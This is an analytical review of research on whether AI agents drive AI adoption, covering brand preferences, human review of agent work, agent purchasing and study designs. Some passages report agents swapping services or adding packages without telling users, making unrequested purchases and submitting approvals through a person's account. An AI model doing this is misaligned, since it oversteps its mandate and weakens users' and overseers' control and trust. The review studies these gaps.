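*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examines models' brand preferences at successive stages of training. It compares their answers to "Can you recommend" a product with their answers to a request simply to name one. Asking for a recommendation shifts the odds towards certain brands even in base models, which have only learned to predict text. The shift grows in all three families of models when developers train them to prefer some answers over others. So, at least for brands, the preference starts with the training text and later tuning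 strengthens it. In one family, half of the answer pairs used for this tuning contained one answer from Qwen 3, a larger model, and one from a much smaller model. That could pass one model's preferences on to another.

Vendors can also influence what agents choose. Ong lists several ways, including documentation written for AI models, direct connections to a product, and instruction files that developers copy into their projects. Ong's company sells tests of this kind to tool makers, so it benefits if they worry about agents' choices. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) sets out a controlled experiment to test whether instruction files change what agents install.

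There is better evidence that advertising copy influences what models recommend. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products, only one of which was from a real brand. When the products had identical specifications, the models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. When an invented brand came with claims of scientific support, some of them fabricated, the models chose it 73% of the time. AI companies could presumably influence models in the same way with claims about productivity.

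The same experiments suggest real quality matters a great deal. An invented brand beat the real one about half the time when its rating was less than a tenth of a star higher. Across a wide range of conditions, ratings, prices and reviews accounted for 82% of the variation in how the models ranked products, and brand for only 1%. Those shares depend on how widely Chu and Hou varied the ratings and prices, but the pattern resembles what Trabelsi and colleagues found with degrees. Models rely on reputation when they have little other information. An agent that looks up prices and reviews before choosing a transcription service may therefore favour AI less than a chatbot that answers from memory.

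Self-preference explains less of the pro-AI bias than it might seem to. The instructions that Trabelsi and colleagues published for their list of recommendations didn't include the models' identities, and GPT-4o showed no preference for its own name under similar conditions. A model could still treat AI in general as related to itself, and newer models may be able to identify themselves without a reminder. But enthusiasm for AI in the training text is a simpler explanation, because it would affect models from every company, and all 11 models overestimated AI.

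Why agents favour AI affects how their influence would appear in adoption data. In a Bass model, recommendations learned from what people write would look like imitation, whereas a constant bias from an AI model's identity would raise the innovation coefficient, p. If agents recommend AI because it is the better choice, many of the same firms would have adopted it later anyway. These causes can operate together. Training data is probably the largest, which would make agents' influence hard to distinguish from ordinary imitation in an adoption curve, although its effects may change abruptly when a new model version replaces an old one.

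### Whether people follow the advice

A biased recommendation drives adoption only if it changes what someone does. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 South Korean employees who had workplace pensions. Each employee divided an imaginary pension among eleven investments, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI-generated portfolio, chosen at random, and could revise their own.

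The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was 37% of the difference between the recommendations they received. It would have been 100% if everyone had followed the advice exactly, and about 0% if everyone had ignored it. About four in five participants changed their portfolios, and those who did mostly moved about halfway towards the advice. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

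Random assignment makes this strong evidence that AI advice changes decisions, even when people give their own judgment more weight. But the 37% can't be read as the share of people who would adopt a product because a chatbot suggested it, since someone can move their pension halfway towards a recommendation, while a shop owner either subscribes to the writing assistant or doesn't.

Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, looked at products and real behaviour. They work for Scrunch AI, a company that runs a panel of people who agree to share both their web browsing and their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Iannelli and Ai picked out cases in which an assistant recommended a brand that the user had not recently searched for or visited. They compared the following week with earlier weeks for the same person:

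| What the user did | Usual weekly rate | Week after the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand on Google | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Viewed the brand on a retailer's site | 0.8% | 1.8% |

For every 1,000 such recommendations, about 43 more people searched for the brand and 24 more visited its website. Searches for brands of the same kind that the assistant had not named rose far less, by 0.6 points, so it's unlikely that users were simply shopping for that type of product. However, someone already interested in a particular brand might have steered the conversation towards it, and Iannelli and Ai can't rule that out without random assignment. They also didn't observe purchases or disclose the panel's size.

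The two studies suggest that advice from AI systems influences people but usually leaves most of the decision to them. Nobody has yet randomly given people neutral or pro-AI advice and recorded whether they start using AI. Trabelsi and colleagues list the effect on users' decisions as future work.

Code is different because users may not realise they are being advised. When Zhang and colleagues showed participants code in which a model had replaced one service with another, 87% accepted the code without noticing the change.

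## Who decides when an agent acts for a person or firm

The participants who accepted code without noticing that a model had replaced one service with another did decide to accept the code, but it is harder to say whether they also decided to use the new service. Some people see an agent as a tool that carries out its user's decisions. Others think that users hand many of those decisions to the agent, often without realising it.

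### The agent as an instrument

If agents are instruments, AI spreads because people set goals that call for it, firms order their staff to use it, and vendors build it into their products. One example is the office manager who picked a transcription service and then told an agent to open the account.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished.

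Employers often decide that their staff will use AI before any agent acts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff in June 2025, setting a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. Most developers started using Claude Code in the wave that followed the email, and output had roughly doubled by April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The paper also cites Shopify, which made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

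When one executive emails developers an order to use an AI product, hundreds of them can start using it within months, faster than ordinary imitation would predict. In adoption data, this could easily be mistaken for the influence of agents, and the order may also coincide with the release of a better agent. The executive may have been copying executives elsewhere, which would make it imitation after all, but the dates on which developers started using the product wouldn't show this.

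Vendors also put AI in front of people who weren't looking for it. JetBrains has built Claude Agent, Codex, GitHub Copilot and OpenCode into the chat window of its code editors, according to its *AI Coding Agents*. Vendors choose the default settings too, and these affect how much an agent does before anyone looks at its work.

### The agent as a delegate

Someone who asks for a working app and accepts whatever the agent installs hasn't chosen the app's parts. In Anthropic's sessions, Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which commands to run. Many choices about AI would be execution decisions. A website owner who asks for a search box has made the planning decision, but the choice between matching keywords and sending every query to a language model may come up only while the agent is writing the code. The figures also leave out sessions that run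 without a person taking part, where people presumably decide less.

An agent could ask the owner which kind of search to build, but it usually picks one itself. In Ong and Vikati's test, Claude Code asked a question or requested permission in only about 8% of cases.

An agent's unexamined choices matter because the agent repeats them. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* points out that a developer who favours a certain library affects a few projects, whereas an agent with the same preference affects many. In JetBrains' survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% were using coding agents at work at least weekly by mid-2026. If agents built a million search boxes in a year and, without being asked, put a language model in one out of every fifty, 20,000 projects would start using AI although nobody had decided that they should.

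The available evidence suggests that such additions were rare in established projects in 2025. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by agents in projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. Only 1.3% added an outside package that the project had not already listed as a dependency. Two of OpenAI's packages were among those that agents most often added to Python projects. Agents added them in 21 and 22 pull requests, so at most 43 of 7,190 pull requests, or 0.6%, added either one. The developers may have asked for AI software in some or all of these cases.

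The rate is probably higher in new projects, where an agent may pick every component. The rate also excludes cases where an agent makes more use of a package the project already has. Twist and Zhang found 65 pull requests with new code that imported OpenAI's main package, three times the number that added the package to a project.

If a person or firm asks an agent to build a chatbot, they have already decided that the product will use a language model, and the agent only carries out that decision. If they ask for a search box, which can work with or without a language model, whoever writes the code decides whether to use one.

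### How much agent work people review

Delegating a choice matters less if someone checks it afterward. Amplifying sampled 268 merged pull requests by coding agents from 30 July to 28 August 2026, in projects that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars. A person other than the author had reviewed 44% of them.

A sample of 268 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, or more if several pull requests come from the same project. Amplifying also reports that nearly all of GitHub Copilot's merged work passes a human reviewer, while most of Codex's and Devin's does not. These comparisons rest on fewer cases, so only very large differences are informative. If an agent has 30 pull requests in the sample, for example, its margin of error is about 18 points. The company's summary says that most merged agent work passes a human reviewer, which contradicts its own figure of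 44%.

Larger but older samples show less human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, of which 61% had no recorded review. Agents did all the reviewing for most of the rest, so people took part in reviewing only 16% of the total.

People don't review much of each other's work on GitHub either. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could make the comparison, people took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human developers'. What reviewers wrote differed more. Commands to an agent made up 26% of people's comments on agents' work, compared with 2% on human developers' work.

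Companies tend to review more, but even there human review can decline as AI writes more of the code. At the company that ordered a doubling of output, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

*Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) found that differences between agents depend partly on where people use them. In 29,585 pull requests, mostly from mid-2025, 90% of those by Copilot's agent went through a review stage, compared with about half of Devin's and Cursor's. Of those from OpenAI's tools, 76.5% went straight to an outcome without one. But in 34 projects that used both kinds of tool, human approval was somewhat more common for the group that included OpenAI's. A project's rules may therefore matter as much as the agent.

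Review records can't prove whether a person checked an agent's work. The developer who requested the work may have read it before merging without recording a review, and an approval may be recorded even though nobody read the work. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found that agents at one startup submitted approvals through a person's account, and the records could not show who had decided.

### Approving a result and choosing among alternatives

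Even careful reviewers may never consider whether the software should use AI. They see one finished result and check whether it works. A search box that calls a language model does work, so nothing prompts the reviewer to think of a keyword search. Rejecting the search box would also mean waiting for another one. If the owner had seen both options at the start, a keyword search that is free to run and a language model that costs $200 a month, using AI would have been a deliberate choice.

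Claude Code's users reject plans much more readily than single steps. They approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each plan is one proposal rather than a list of alternatives, but changing course is easy at that stage.

Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them isn't necessarily careless. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic published the results to support a product change, so it had an interest in showing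 that manual approval works badly.

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. This mode hands most approvals to an automated check, which blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Writing code that will later send search queries to a language model doesn't clearly fit any of those descriptions, so the check would probably allow it. The owner might then not learn that the agent had chosen a language model until they saw the finished code or the first bill.

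### What agents can buy

Purchases should be easier to control, because firms already have rules about who may spend money and on what. In 2026, several companies began offering ways for agents to pay within such rules.

In April, Cloudflare (2026), which sells hosting and other internet services, announced that an agent could open an account for its user, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and put an app online. A person must still accept Cloudflare's terms of service. The scheme runs through Stripe Projects, a service from the payments company Stripe that was then in open beta, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains* (2026).

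In the process described in Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users*, the user logs in to Stripe, starts a project and tells the agent what to build. The agent searches a catalogue of services, signs up for what it needs, and pays with a token that stands in for the user's card number. By default, it can spend $100 a month with each provider, and the user can raise the limit. An agent that signed up with ten providers could therefore spend $1,000 a month without anyone changing the settings.

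Agents can also use company cards. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026) names Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate as financial firms whose cards let agents pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies. Such a card can cover anything from a single transaction to a recurring budget. But an agent can stay within its spending limit and still make purchases it wasn't authorized to make, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) notes. Suppose the office manager's agent has $200 a month for getting meetings written up. If it spends $40 on transcription and $30 on an AI scheduling assistant that nobody mentioned, the card's limit won't block either purchase.

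A firm can set narrower rules, for instance by listing approved suppliers. PYMNTS's *B2B Software's Next Competitive Moat Is Permission, Not UX* (2026) describes systems in which an employee states the desired outcome and software handles procurement, approvals and payment within the company's rules. A person then decides what kinds of purchase are acceptable but may never consider the particular product.

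Consumer agents can already find and cancel unused subscriptions, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026). When an agent cancels a forgotten AI writing assistant, the number of AI subscriptions falls, but a Bass model would not show the drop because it counts only first adoptions.

Controlled studies show how much a buyer's instructions matter. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how a product's price, its position on the page and its badges affected the choices of shopping agents. The estimates below, converted from the study's coefficients, show how each feature multiplied the odds that an agent would pick a product:

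| Feature | Standard instructions | Told to ignore position and prioritise price |
|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Place in the top row | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Price 10% higher | 0.83 | 0.53 |

With standard instructions, the website's endorsement badge had a very large effect on the agent's choice. The effect nearly disappeared when the user gave the agent a clear criterion. An agent told to find the cheapest adequate way of getting meetings written up is therefore much closer to being its user's instrument than one told only to get them written up. The study tested models from 2025 and did not measure whether agents prefer products that use AI.

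The payment schemes establish what agents can buy, but not whether any agent has bought an AI service on its own authority, meaning that nobody asked for the product, approved it, or set a rule that covered it. A $30 subscription bought this way could easily go unnoticed. Finding such purchases would require matching payment records with the instructions each agent received.

### A scale of delegation

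Engineers have long graded automation by how much a person decides. Chung and Hassan apply one such scale, by Sheridan and Verplank, to coding agents. At its lower levels, a computer suggests options and a person chooses. Further up, the computer acts once a person approves, and then without asking. A version for adoption could have five levels:

| Level | Who decides | Documented cases |
|---|---|---|
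| 1 | A person or firm chooses, and an agent at most carries out the choice | The company that ordered a doubling of output and supplied the tools (He and colleagues) |
| 2 | An agent makes a proposal, and a person decides before it acts | Claude Code's plans, of which users reject 39% (Anthropic) |
| 3 | An agent chooses, and a person checks the finished result | The 44% of sampled pull requests with a human reviewer (Amplifying) |
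| 4 | An agent chooses within limits that a person set, and nobody checks the particular choice | Possible with agents' subscriptions under the $100 limit (Neowin) |
| 5 | An agent chooses, with no limit that covers the choice, and no human sees it | No confirmed case |

Many cases are hard to assign to one level. The 56% of pull requests without a human reviewer could belong at any level, depending on what the developers asked for and whether they read the code. The closest candidates for level 5 are 21 pull requests in Chung and Hassan's data that an automated account merged with no recorded review. But a person may have set up the automation to merge any code that passed its tests, which would put these pull requests at level 4.

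At most 43 pull requests added OpenAI's packages. These are at level 1 if the developers asked for those packages, and at level 3 or beyond if the developers asked only for a feature.

An adoption's level on the scale doesn't show whether it was agent-driven. A project whose developer asked for a chatbot would have adopted AI anyway, even if no human saw which model the agent picked. But the office manager at level 1 might have heard of the transcription service from a chatbot the week before.

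## Studies that could separate agents from human imitation

If the office manager did hear of the transcription service from a chatbot, the chatbot's log records the advice and the agent's log records the sign-up, but nothing links the two. Even linked logs wouldn't show whether the manager would have found the service anyway. Researchers therefore need fuller records of each adoption, as well as cases where agents' advice changes for reasons unrelated to what people are copying from each other.

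### The minimum provenance record

A provenance record is a log of who proposed, chose, approved and carried out an adoption, and which model was involved. For the company with the new search box, a minimal record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Why a researcher needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Add a search box", with no mention of AI | To set aside people who asked for AI |
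| Options shown | None; the owner saw only the finished code | To know whether the owner had a choice |
| Who chose | The coding agent | To count the choice as the agent's |
| Who approved | The owner, without a recorded review | To place the case on the scale of delegation |
| Model version | The exact version string | To link a change in choices to an update |
| Time | 3 March, 14:10 | To establish what came first |
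| Lasting use | Still sending queries to a model after 90 days | To leave out abandoned experiments |

The list of options should distinguish a recommendation from a passing mention. In their test of Claude Code, Ong and Vikati recorded the agent's first choice, any alternatives it recommended, and products it only mentioned. Claude Code mentioned Redux, a popular tool for web apps, 23 times but recommended it only twice, both times as an alternative to its first choice.

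The record of what the agent installed should come from the code, because agents can add a package without telling the user. The protocol in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* extracts every import and install command and compares them with the agent's message to the user. It also separates packages the code uses from those it imports but never calls.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) offers a workable definition of lasting use. The study followed Microsoft engineers who could start using Copilot CLI, a coding agent from GitHub, and counted adopters as retained if they used it on at least 5 of their first 14 days. Different factors predicted trying the tool and keeping it. Engineers who had used an older Copilot product on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI than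 engineers who had never used the older product, but somewhat lower odds of keeping the new one.

The approval field must record whether a company made the choice for its staff. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their study before Microsoft moved most engineers off Claude Code, because engineers who switched because they were told to would have looked like voluntary adopters of Copilot CLI.

Researchers also need records of people who did not adopt. Microsoft had a list of every eligible engineer, so Murphy-Hill and colleagues could estimate human influence week by week. An engineer's odds of first using Copilot CLI were 216% higher if more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager had recently used it than if none had. They were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager had used it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared engineers in the same week and division, but acknowledge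 that they can't separate the influence of colleagues from the tendency of similar engineers to work together.

Adding agents' advice to this model would take one more variable. But engineers who like AI probably consult agents more often, so the new variable would have the same problem.

### Randomly changing what agents recommend

Randomization can separate an agent's influence from human imitation. When a request neither asks for AI nor rules it out, a company could have its agent suggest an AI option to a random half of users and not to the rest. Enthusiasts and their friends would be about equally common in both groups, so any large difference in later AI use would come from the suggestion.

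A milder version changes only the order of the options an agent sees. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* did this in a mock online shop by shuffling the positions of eight products on the page. Moving a product from the rightmost column to the leftmost tripled its odds of being selected by GPT-4.1, while Claude Sonnet 4 more often selected products in the two middle columns. Position can therefore change an agent's choice even when the products stay the same, but the effect differs between models, so researchers have to measure it for each one.

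Suppose moving the AI option to a favoured position in the list raises the share of requests in which the agent picks AI from 40% to 60%. Ninety days later, 34% of users who had the reordered list are using AI, compared with 30% of the others. The reordering produced 20 extra picks and 4 extra lasting adoptions per 100 requests, so one extra pick in five led to lasting use that would not have happened otherwise. In the other four, the user would have ended up with AI anyway or did not keep it. This calculation assumes that order affects adoption only through the agent's pick, which would be false if users also read the list.

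Withholding AI altogether is harder. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this when it measured how much AI speeds up programmers. Developers submitted tasks, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It concluded that the experiment gave an unreliable signal of the speedup.

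A study of recommendations could leave the agent in place and change only whether it suggests AI products. Users would have less reason to drop out than if the agent were removed, although some would get worse advice when the agent left out an AI product that was their best option. Limiting the experiment to requests where the options are about equally good would reduce this problem.

Imitation can still distort the comparison. If firms that got no AI recommendation copy firms that did, the two groups become more alike and the estimated effect is too small. Researchers can measure this imitation by also varying how many firms in each town get the recommendation. Suppose that 10% of firms adopt AI in towns where no agent recommends it. In towns where agents recommend it to half the firms, 18% of the firms that got the recommendation adopt, and so do 12% of the others. The 2 extra points among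 the others come from imitation, and the 6-point gap between the two groups in the same towns is the direct effect of the recommendation. Researchers would need many towns, and firms that mostly copy others in the same town.

### Before and after a model update

Sometimes a new model suddenly changes an agent's default choice, as when Claude Code switched from Prisma to Drizzle in Ong and Vikati's test. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that replacing a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release changed which products the agent bought, even though the products were the same. The paper compares model upgrades to demand shocks.

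Suppose an update makes a product the default, and researchers track its share of new projects:

| New projects | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by agents | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Built without agents | 10% | 13% | +3 points |

The product's share also rose 3 points in other projects, so the product was becoming more popular anyway. Subtracting that rise leaves an effect of 27 points. If agents build 30% of all projects, the update raised the product's overall share by 0.3 × 27, or about 8 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used a version of it to compare projects that began using coding agents with similar projects that did not.

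The second group is essential. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) tested whether the growth of new software packages changed in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. The annual growth rate fell by about 14 points on the main site for Python packages and rose by about 42 points on the one for Ruby. A researcher with data from only one site could have concluded that ChatGPT slowed growth or that it sped growth up, depending on the site.

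The calculation assumes that without the update, the product would have gained the same 3 points in agent-built projects. That may be wrong, because developers who use agents may also adopt new tools sooner. A better comparison group would be projects built with another agent whose default did not change at the time. Amplifying found that the tools Codex and Claude Code picked most often differed in 5 of 12 categories, so their defaults do not always change together.

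Researchers can also test the method on a date when nothing happened. In a separate analysis of the two tools' effect on output, Murphy-Hill and colleagues pretended the rollout had begun three months early and found an effect of −1.1%, close to the zero they expected.

*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agent use in new projects rose very steeply in early 2026, so the people behind agent-built projects after an update may differ from those before it. One developer created more projects with traces of agents during the study than Microsoft did. Following the same developers through the update would keep the groups comparable, and giving each developer equal weight would prevent the most prolific from dominating the results.

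An update also changes many defaults at once, and some changes reduce adoption. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the earlier requests with newer Claude models and found that custom code rose from 11% of choices with Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Fable 5. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, a store of recent results that speeds up a program, but Fable 5 did 57% of the time.

Running identical requests on the old and new models shows which defaults changed and by how much. Each request needs several runs, because in Ong and Vikati's test Claude Code gave the same answer in all three runs in only 73% of cases. If adoption rises most for the products whose defaults changed most, that strengthens the case that the update caused the rise.

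### Adapting the update design to AI use

The 27-point effect doesn't show that the update increased the use of AI, because the product may have replaced other AI products. Suppose it is an AI search service, and researchers record how every new project with a search box handles searches:

| Search method | Agent-built, before | Agent-built, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
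| The new default (uses AI) | 10% | 40% | 10% | 13% |
| Another AI product | 30% | 5% | 30% | 29% |
| No AI | 60% | 55% | 60% | 58% |
| **All AI use** | **40%** | **45%** | **40%** | **42%** |

AI use rose by 5 points in agent-built projects and 2 points in the others, so the update raised AI use in agent-built projects by 3 points. The other 24 of the 27 points came from rival AI products. Agents built 30% of all projects, so the update raised AI use across all projects by about 1 point.

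As with Vercel's 20-fold difference, the comparison should include only owners who did not ask for AI. Public code doesn't contain the owners' requests, so a study based on it can give stronger evidence of the shift between products than of the rise in AI use.

Effects on AI use may also be too small to detect in established projects, where Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely add new packages. If 0.6% of pull requests in such projects add an AI package, researchers would need about 6,500 pull requests in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that share. Studies of new projects should need fewer cases because the projects' components have not yet been chosen.

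### Agent outages

When an agent stops working for a few hours, people who rely on it lose its advice but can still copy their colleagues. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a sudden loss of access gives a more precise estimate of an AI system's effect than gradual adoption does, because people choose when to adopt but not when to lose access.

Financial researchers have used this method to show that chatbots influence decisions. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025) that stock trading fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just released news. Another study bears more directly on whether AI steers choices. According to WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025), small investors' trades began to match an AI reading of the news almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and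 the match fell away during outages.

Adoption is harder to study this way, because people who can't sign up during an outage may sign up later. Suppose an AI service normally gets 100 sign-ups an hour. During a four-hour outage of a popular agent, the service gets 240 sign-ups instead of 400, and over the next two days it gets 120 more than usual. The outage delayed 120 sign-ups and prevented 40. The initial drop of 160, or 40%, is a rough estimate of how many adoptions normally pass through the agent, including those where it only fills in the form.

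The 40 lost sign-ups are better evidence of agent-driven adoption, but they may understate it. Some of the 120 people who signed up late may have waited for the agent to return and then followed its recommendation. A short outage can't show what they would have done without the agent.

The method also assumes that the outage affects nothing else. If ChatGPT fails because OpenAI's models are down, other companies' products that use those models may fail too, and people won't sign up for a product that isn't working. Colleagues may be harder to reach as well. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) notes that a Cloudflare failure in November 2025 disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. During an outage, some users will ask another agent instead.

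Useful outages are rare. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* identified only 21 full ChatGPT outages during US stock-trading hours in 2023 and 2024. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) got more information from each outage by measuring how many seconds of it fell between a student's first and last attempts at a question. A company with detailed logs could likewise compare customers who were choosing a product when the agent failed with customers who had finished an hour earlier.

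### Sectors with different exposure

Researchers without access to company logs can compare sectors. If agents drive adoption, a major agent release should speed up adoption most in sectors where firms already used agents heavily. Suppose 40% of software firms and 10% of restaurants use agents before a release, and AI adoption then speeds up by 6 percentage points a year among software firms and 2 points among restaurants. The estimated effect would be an extra 4 points a year for a 30-point difference in prior agent use.

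*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to Italy, where the data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023. During the ban, Italian firms with more exposure to the technology underperformed less exposed firms by around 9%. The ban stopped people from using ChatGPT for work as well as for advice, so a similar study of adoption would need a rule that restricts only what agents recommend.

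This design requires the strongest assumption of the four, that the sectors would otherwise have changed in parallel. Software firms use agents heavily partly because AI is useful to them, and a better model is also likely to help them more than it helps restaurants. Researchers should measure exposure before the release, so that the release can't influence it, and check whether adoption also grew faster in the same sectors after earlier models that could not act as agents. A study of 20 sectors has only about 20 independent comparisons, however many firms answer the survey. The result would be suggestive at best, but government surveys could supply much of the data.

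### Models in which adoptions trigger adoptions

A Hawkes process is a model in which each event raises the chance of more events for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. It can describe how human and agent adoptions feed each other. The rate of human adoptions at time t is:

λ_H(t) = μ_H + Σ φ_HH(t − s) + Σ φ_HA(t − s)

Here μ_H is the rate of human adoptions caused by outside factors such as advertising. The first sum runs over the times s of all past human adoptions, and the second over the times of all past agent adoptions. Each φ is the boost that remains from an adoption at time s, which usually fades over time. Agent adoptions have a matching equation. The area under φ_HA is the average number of human adoptions that one agent adoption directly triggers.

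Langrené and colleagues explain that the Bass model is a special case in which the boost from each adopter never fades and a person's own rate of adoption falls to zero once they adopt.

In this section, a human event is an adoption that a person chose, and an agent event is one that an agent chose. If the office manager picks a service and an agent opens the account, that is a human event, so the model needs the "who chose" field of the provenance record. Suppose the data give these averages:

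| | Human events it triggers | Agent events it triggers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human event | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| One agent event | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If an advertisement persuades 100 people to adopt, their adoptions trigger 50 human and 30 agent events. Those 80 events trigger 64 more, and each later generation is 80% as large as the one before. The total is 500 events, 286 human and 214 agent. Without agent events, the same advertisement would have led to only 200 adoptions. In this model, agents account for the other 300, including 86 adoptions that people chose after an agent's adoption earlier in the chain.

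The growth factor from one generation to the next eventually settles at the largest eigenvalue of the table. Here the eigenvalues solve x² − 1.1x + 0.24 = 0, so they are 0.8 and 0.3. *Hierarchy of Temporal Responses of Multivariate Self-Excited Epidemic Processes* (2011) gives the general rule that the process is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below 1. At 0.8, growth dies out unless advertising, news or another outside influence keeps starting new chains.

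If one agent event triggers 0.9 agent events instead of 0.6, the equation becomes x² − 1.4x + 0.39 = 0, and the largest eigenvalue rises to about 1.02. Each agent event now triggers 1.1 events in total, while each human event still triggers 0.8. The mix settles at about 72% agent events, so each generation is slightly larger than the one before, and growth can sustain itself without outside input.

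It can't sustain itself without people, however. Each agent event would trigger only 0.9 further agent events on average, and a loop of agents alone would need more than 1 to keep going. A largest eigenvalue above 1 also doesn't show that agents are responsible, because people could push it above 1 by themselves if they copied each other enough.

Market size also limits growth if each firm can adopt only once, because every adoption leaves fewer firms that could follow. Multiplying 1.02 by the share of firms still without AI gives a figure below 1 once about 2% have adopted. Self-sustaining growth is therefore more plausible for new software projects, which people and agents can keep creating, than for first adoptions by firms.

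The table is difficult to estimate. In *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) simulated events that did not trigger each other but whose rate changed between periods. The fitted model gave a branching ratio, the average number of events that each event triggers, of almost 1 when the true value was 0. A price cut that raised AI adoptions from 10 to 100 a day could cause the same error, because the later adoptions would be close together in time. Modellers should let the outside rate μ change when prices change or new products appear, and then check whether the model still fits the pattern of events.

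Filimonov and Sornette point out that estimates can also be too low, because some chains began before the data start or continue after they end. With errors in both directions, an estimate of 1.02 would be hard to tell from one of 0.98.

Even a good fit shows only that some events help predict others. *Analysis of order book flows using a nonparametric estimation* (2017) calls the relationships in such a model causal in this sense, known as Granger causality. If a news story led agents to choose an AI product on Monday and people to choose it on Tuesday, the model could wrongly attribute the people's choices to the agents' choices. Experiments that randomly change agents' choices could supply the agent row of the table, and the model could then estimate how far the effects spread.

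### Results for and against

The claim to test is that some new AI use is agent-driven. Researchers should decide in advance how large an effect would matter. If they settle on 2 percentage points of lasting AI use, the possible results would bear on the claim as follows:

| Result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| A random change in recommendations raises lasting AI use by 2 points or more | Strong support |
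| After an update, AI use rises in agent-built projects whose owners did not ask for AI, and it falls again when the default changes back | Support |
| AI use rises at first, but the comparison group catches up within a year | Supports an effect on timing and weakens the case for a higher final level |
| One product gains share while total AI use stays the same | Supports influence over brands and weakens the case that agents add AI |
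| Sign-ups fall during an outage and fully recover afterward | Little support, because the agent may only have carried out people's choices |
| A large random change in recommendations has an effect reliably below 2 points | Refutes a material effect for the agents and decisions tested |

Failing to find an effect shows that it is small only if the study is precise enough to rule out a large one. Suppose about 30% of users adopt AI and a study estimates an effect of 0.2 percentage points. With 500 users in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5.5 to 5.9 points, so a large effect remains possible. With 10,000 in each group, it runs from about −1.1 to 1.5, which rules out an effect of 2 points. The study would also have to confirm that the agents' advice changed.

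A negative result would apply only to the agents, period and decisions studied. For example, shop owners might ignore a chatbot's advice while software firms keep most of what their coding agents install.

### Who holds the data

Usually no single organisation has the whole record. Agent makers have the requests, the options and the model versions. Hosting companies and code repository operators can see whether software stays in use, payment firms can see whether someone keeps paying, and the customer knows who approved the choice. Platforms' existing counts cover parts of this record, mostly what agents did.

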